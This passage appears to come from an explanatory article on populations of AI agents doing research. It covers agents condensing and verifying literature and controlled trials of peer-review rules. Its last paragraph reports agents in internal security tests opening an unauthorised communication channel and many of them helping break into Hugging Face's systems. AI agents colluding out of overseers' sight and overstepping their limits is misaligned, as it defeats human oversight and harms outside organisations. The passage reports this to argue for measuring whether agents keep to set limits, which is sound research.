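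A developer could instead ask an agent to pick the most important papers for people to read, but the result would then depend on that agent's judgement. To reduce the reading another way, Bowkis and colleagues propose that one agent produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research, and that a second agent try to predict the original conclusions from them. Good predictions would show that the new studies are faithful to the research, but not that the research is right, so people should also examine the assumptions that many papers share, as in the example of the ten papers.

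### Testing institutions in controlled trials

Törnberg points out that researchers could give matched populations of AI agents the same models, tasks and resources and change only the rules for peer review. They could, for instance, compare paid with voluntary reviewing and count how many known errors survive under each. Nobody can rerun twenty years of human science this way. In a small precedent cited by Asaria and colleagues, 16 agents organised with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than 16 independent agents with the same budget.

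Such trials could replace much of the guesswork in choosing a design, but the results may not hold for the next model. Researchers also need to measure more than productivity. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They divided up work and shared discoveries effectively, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Törnberg therefore recommends measuring, in every trial, both what a population can accomplish and whether it keeps to the aims and limits that people set.
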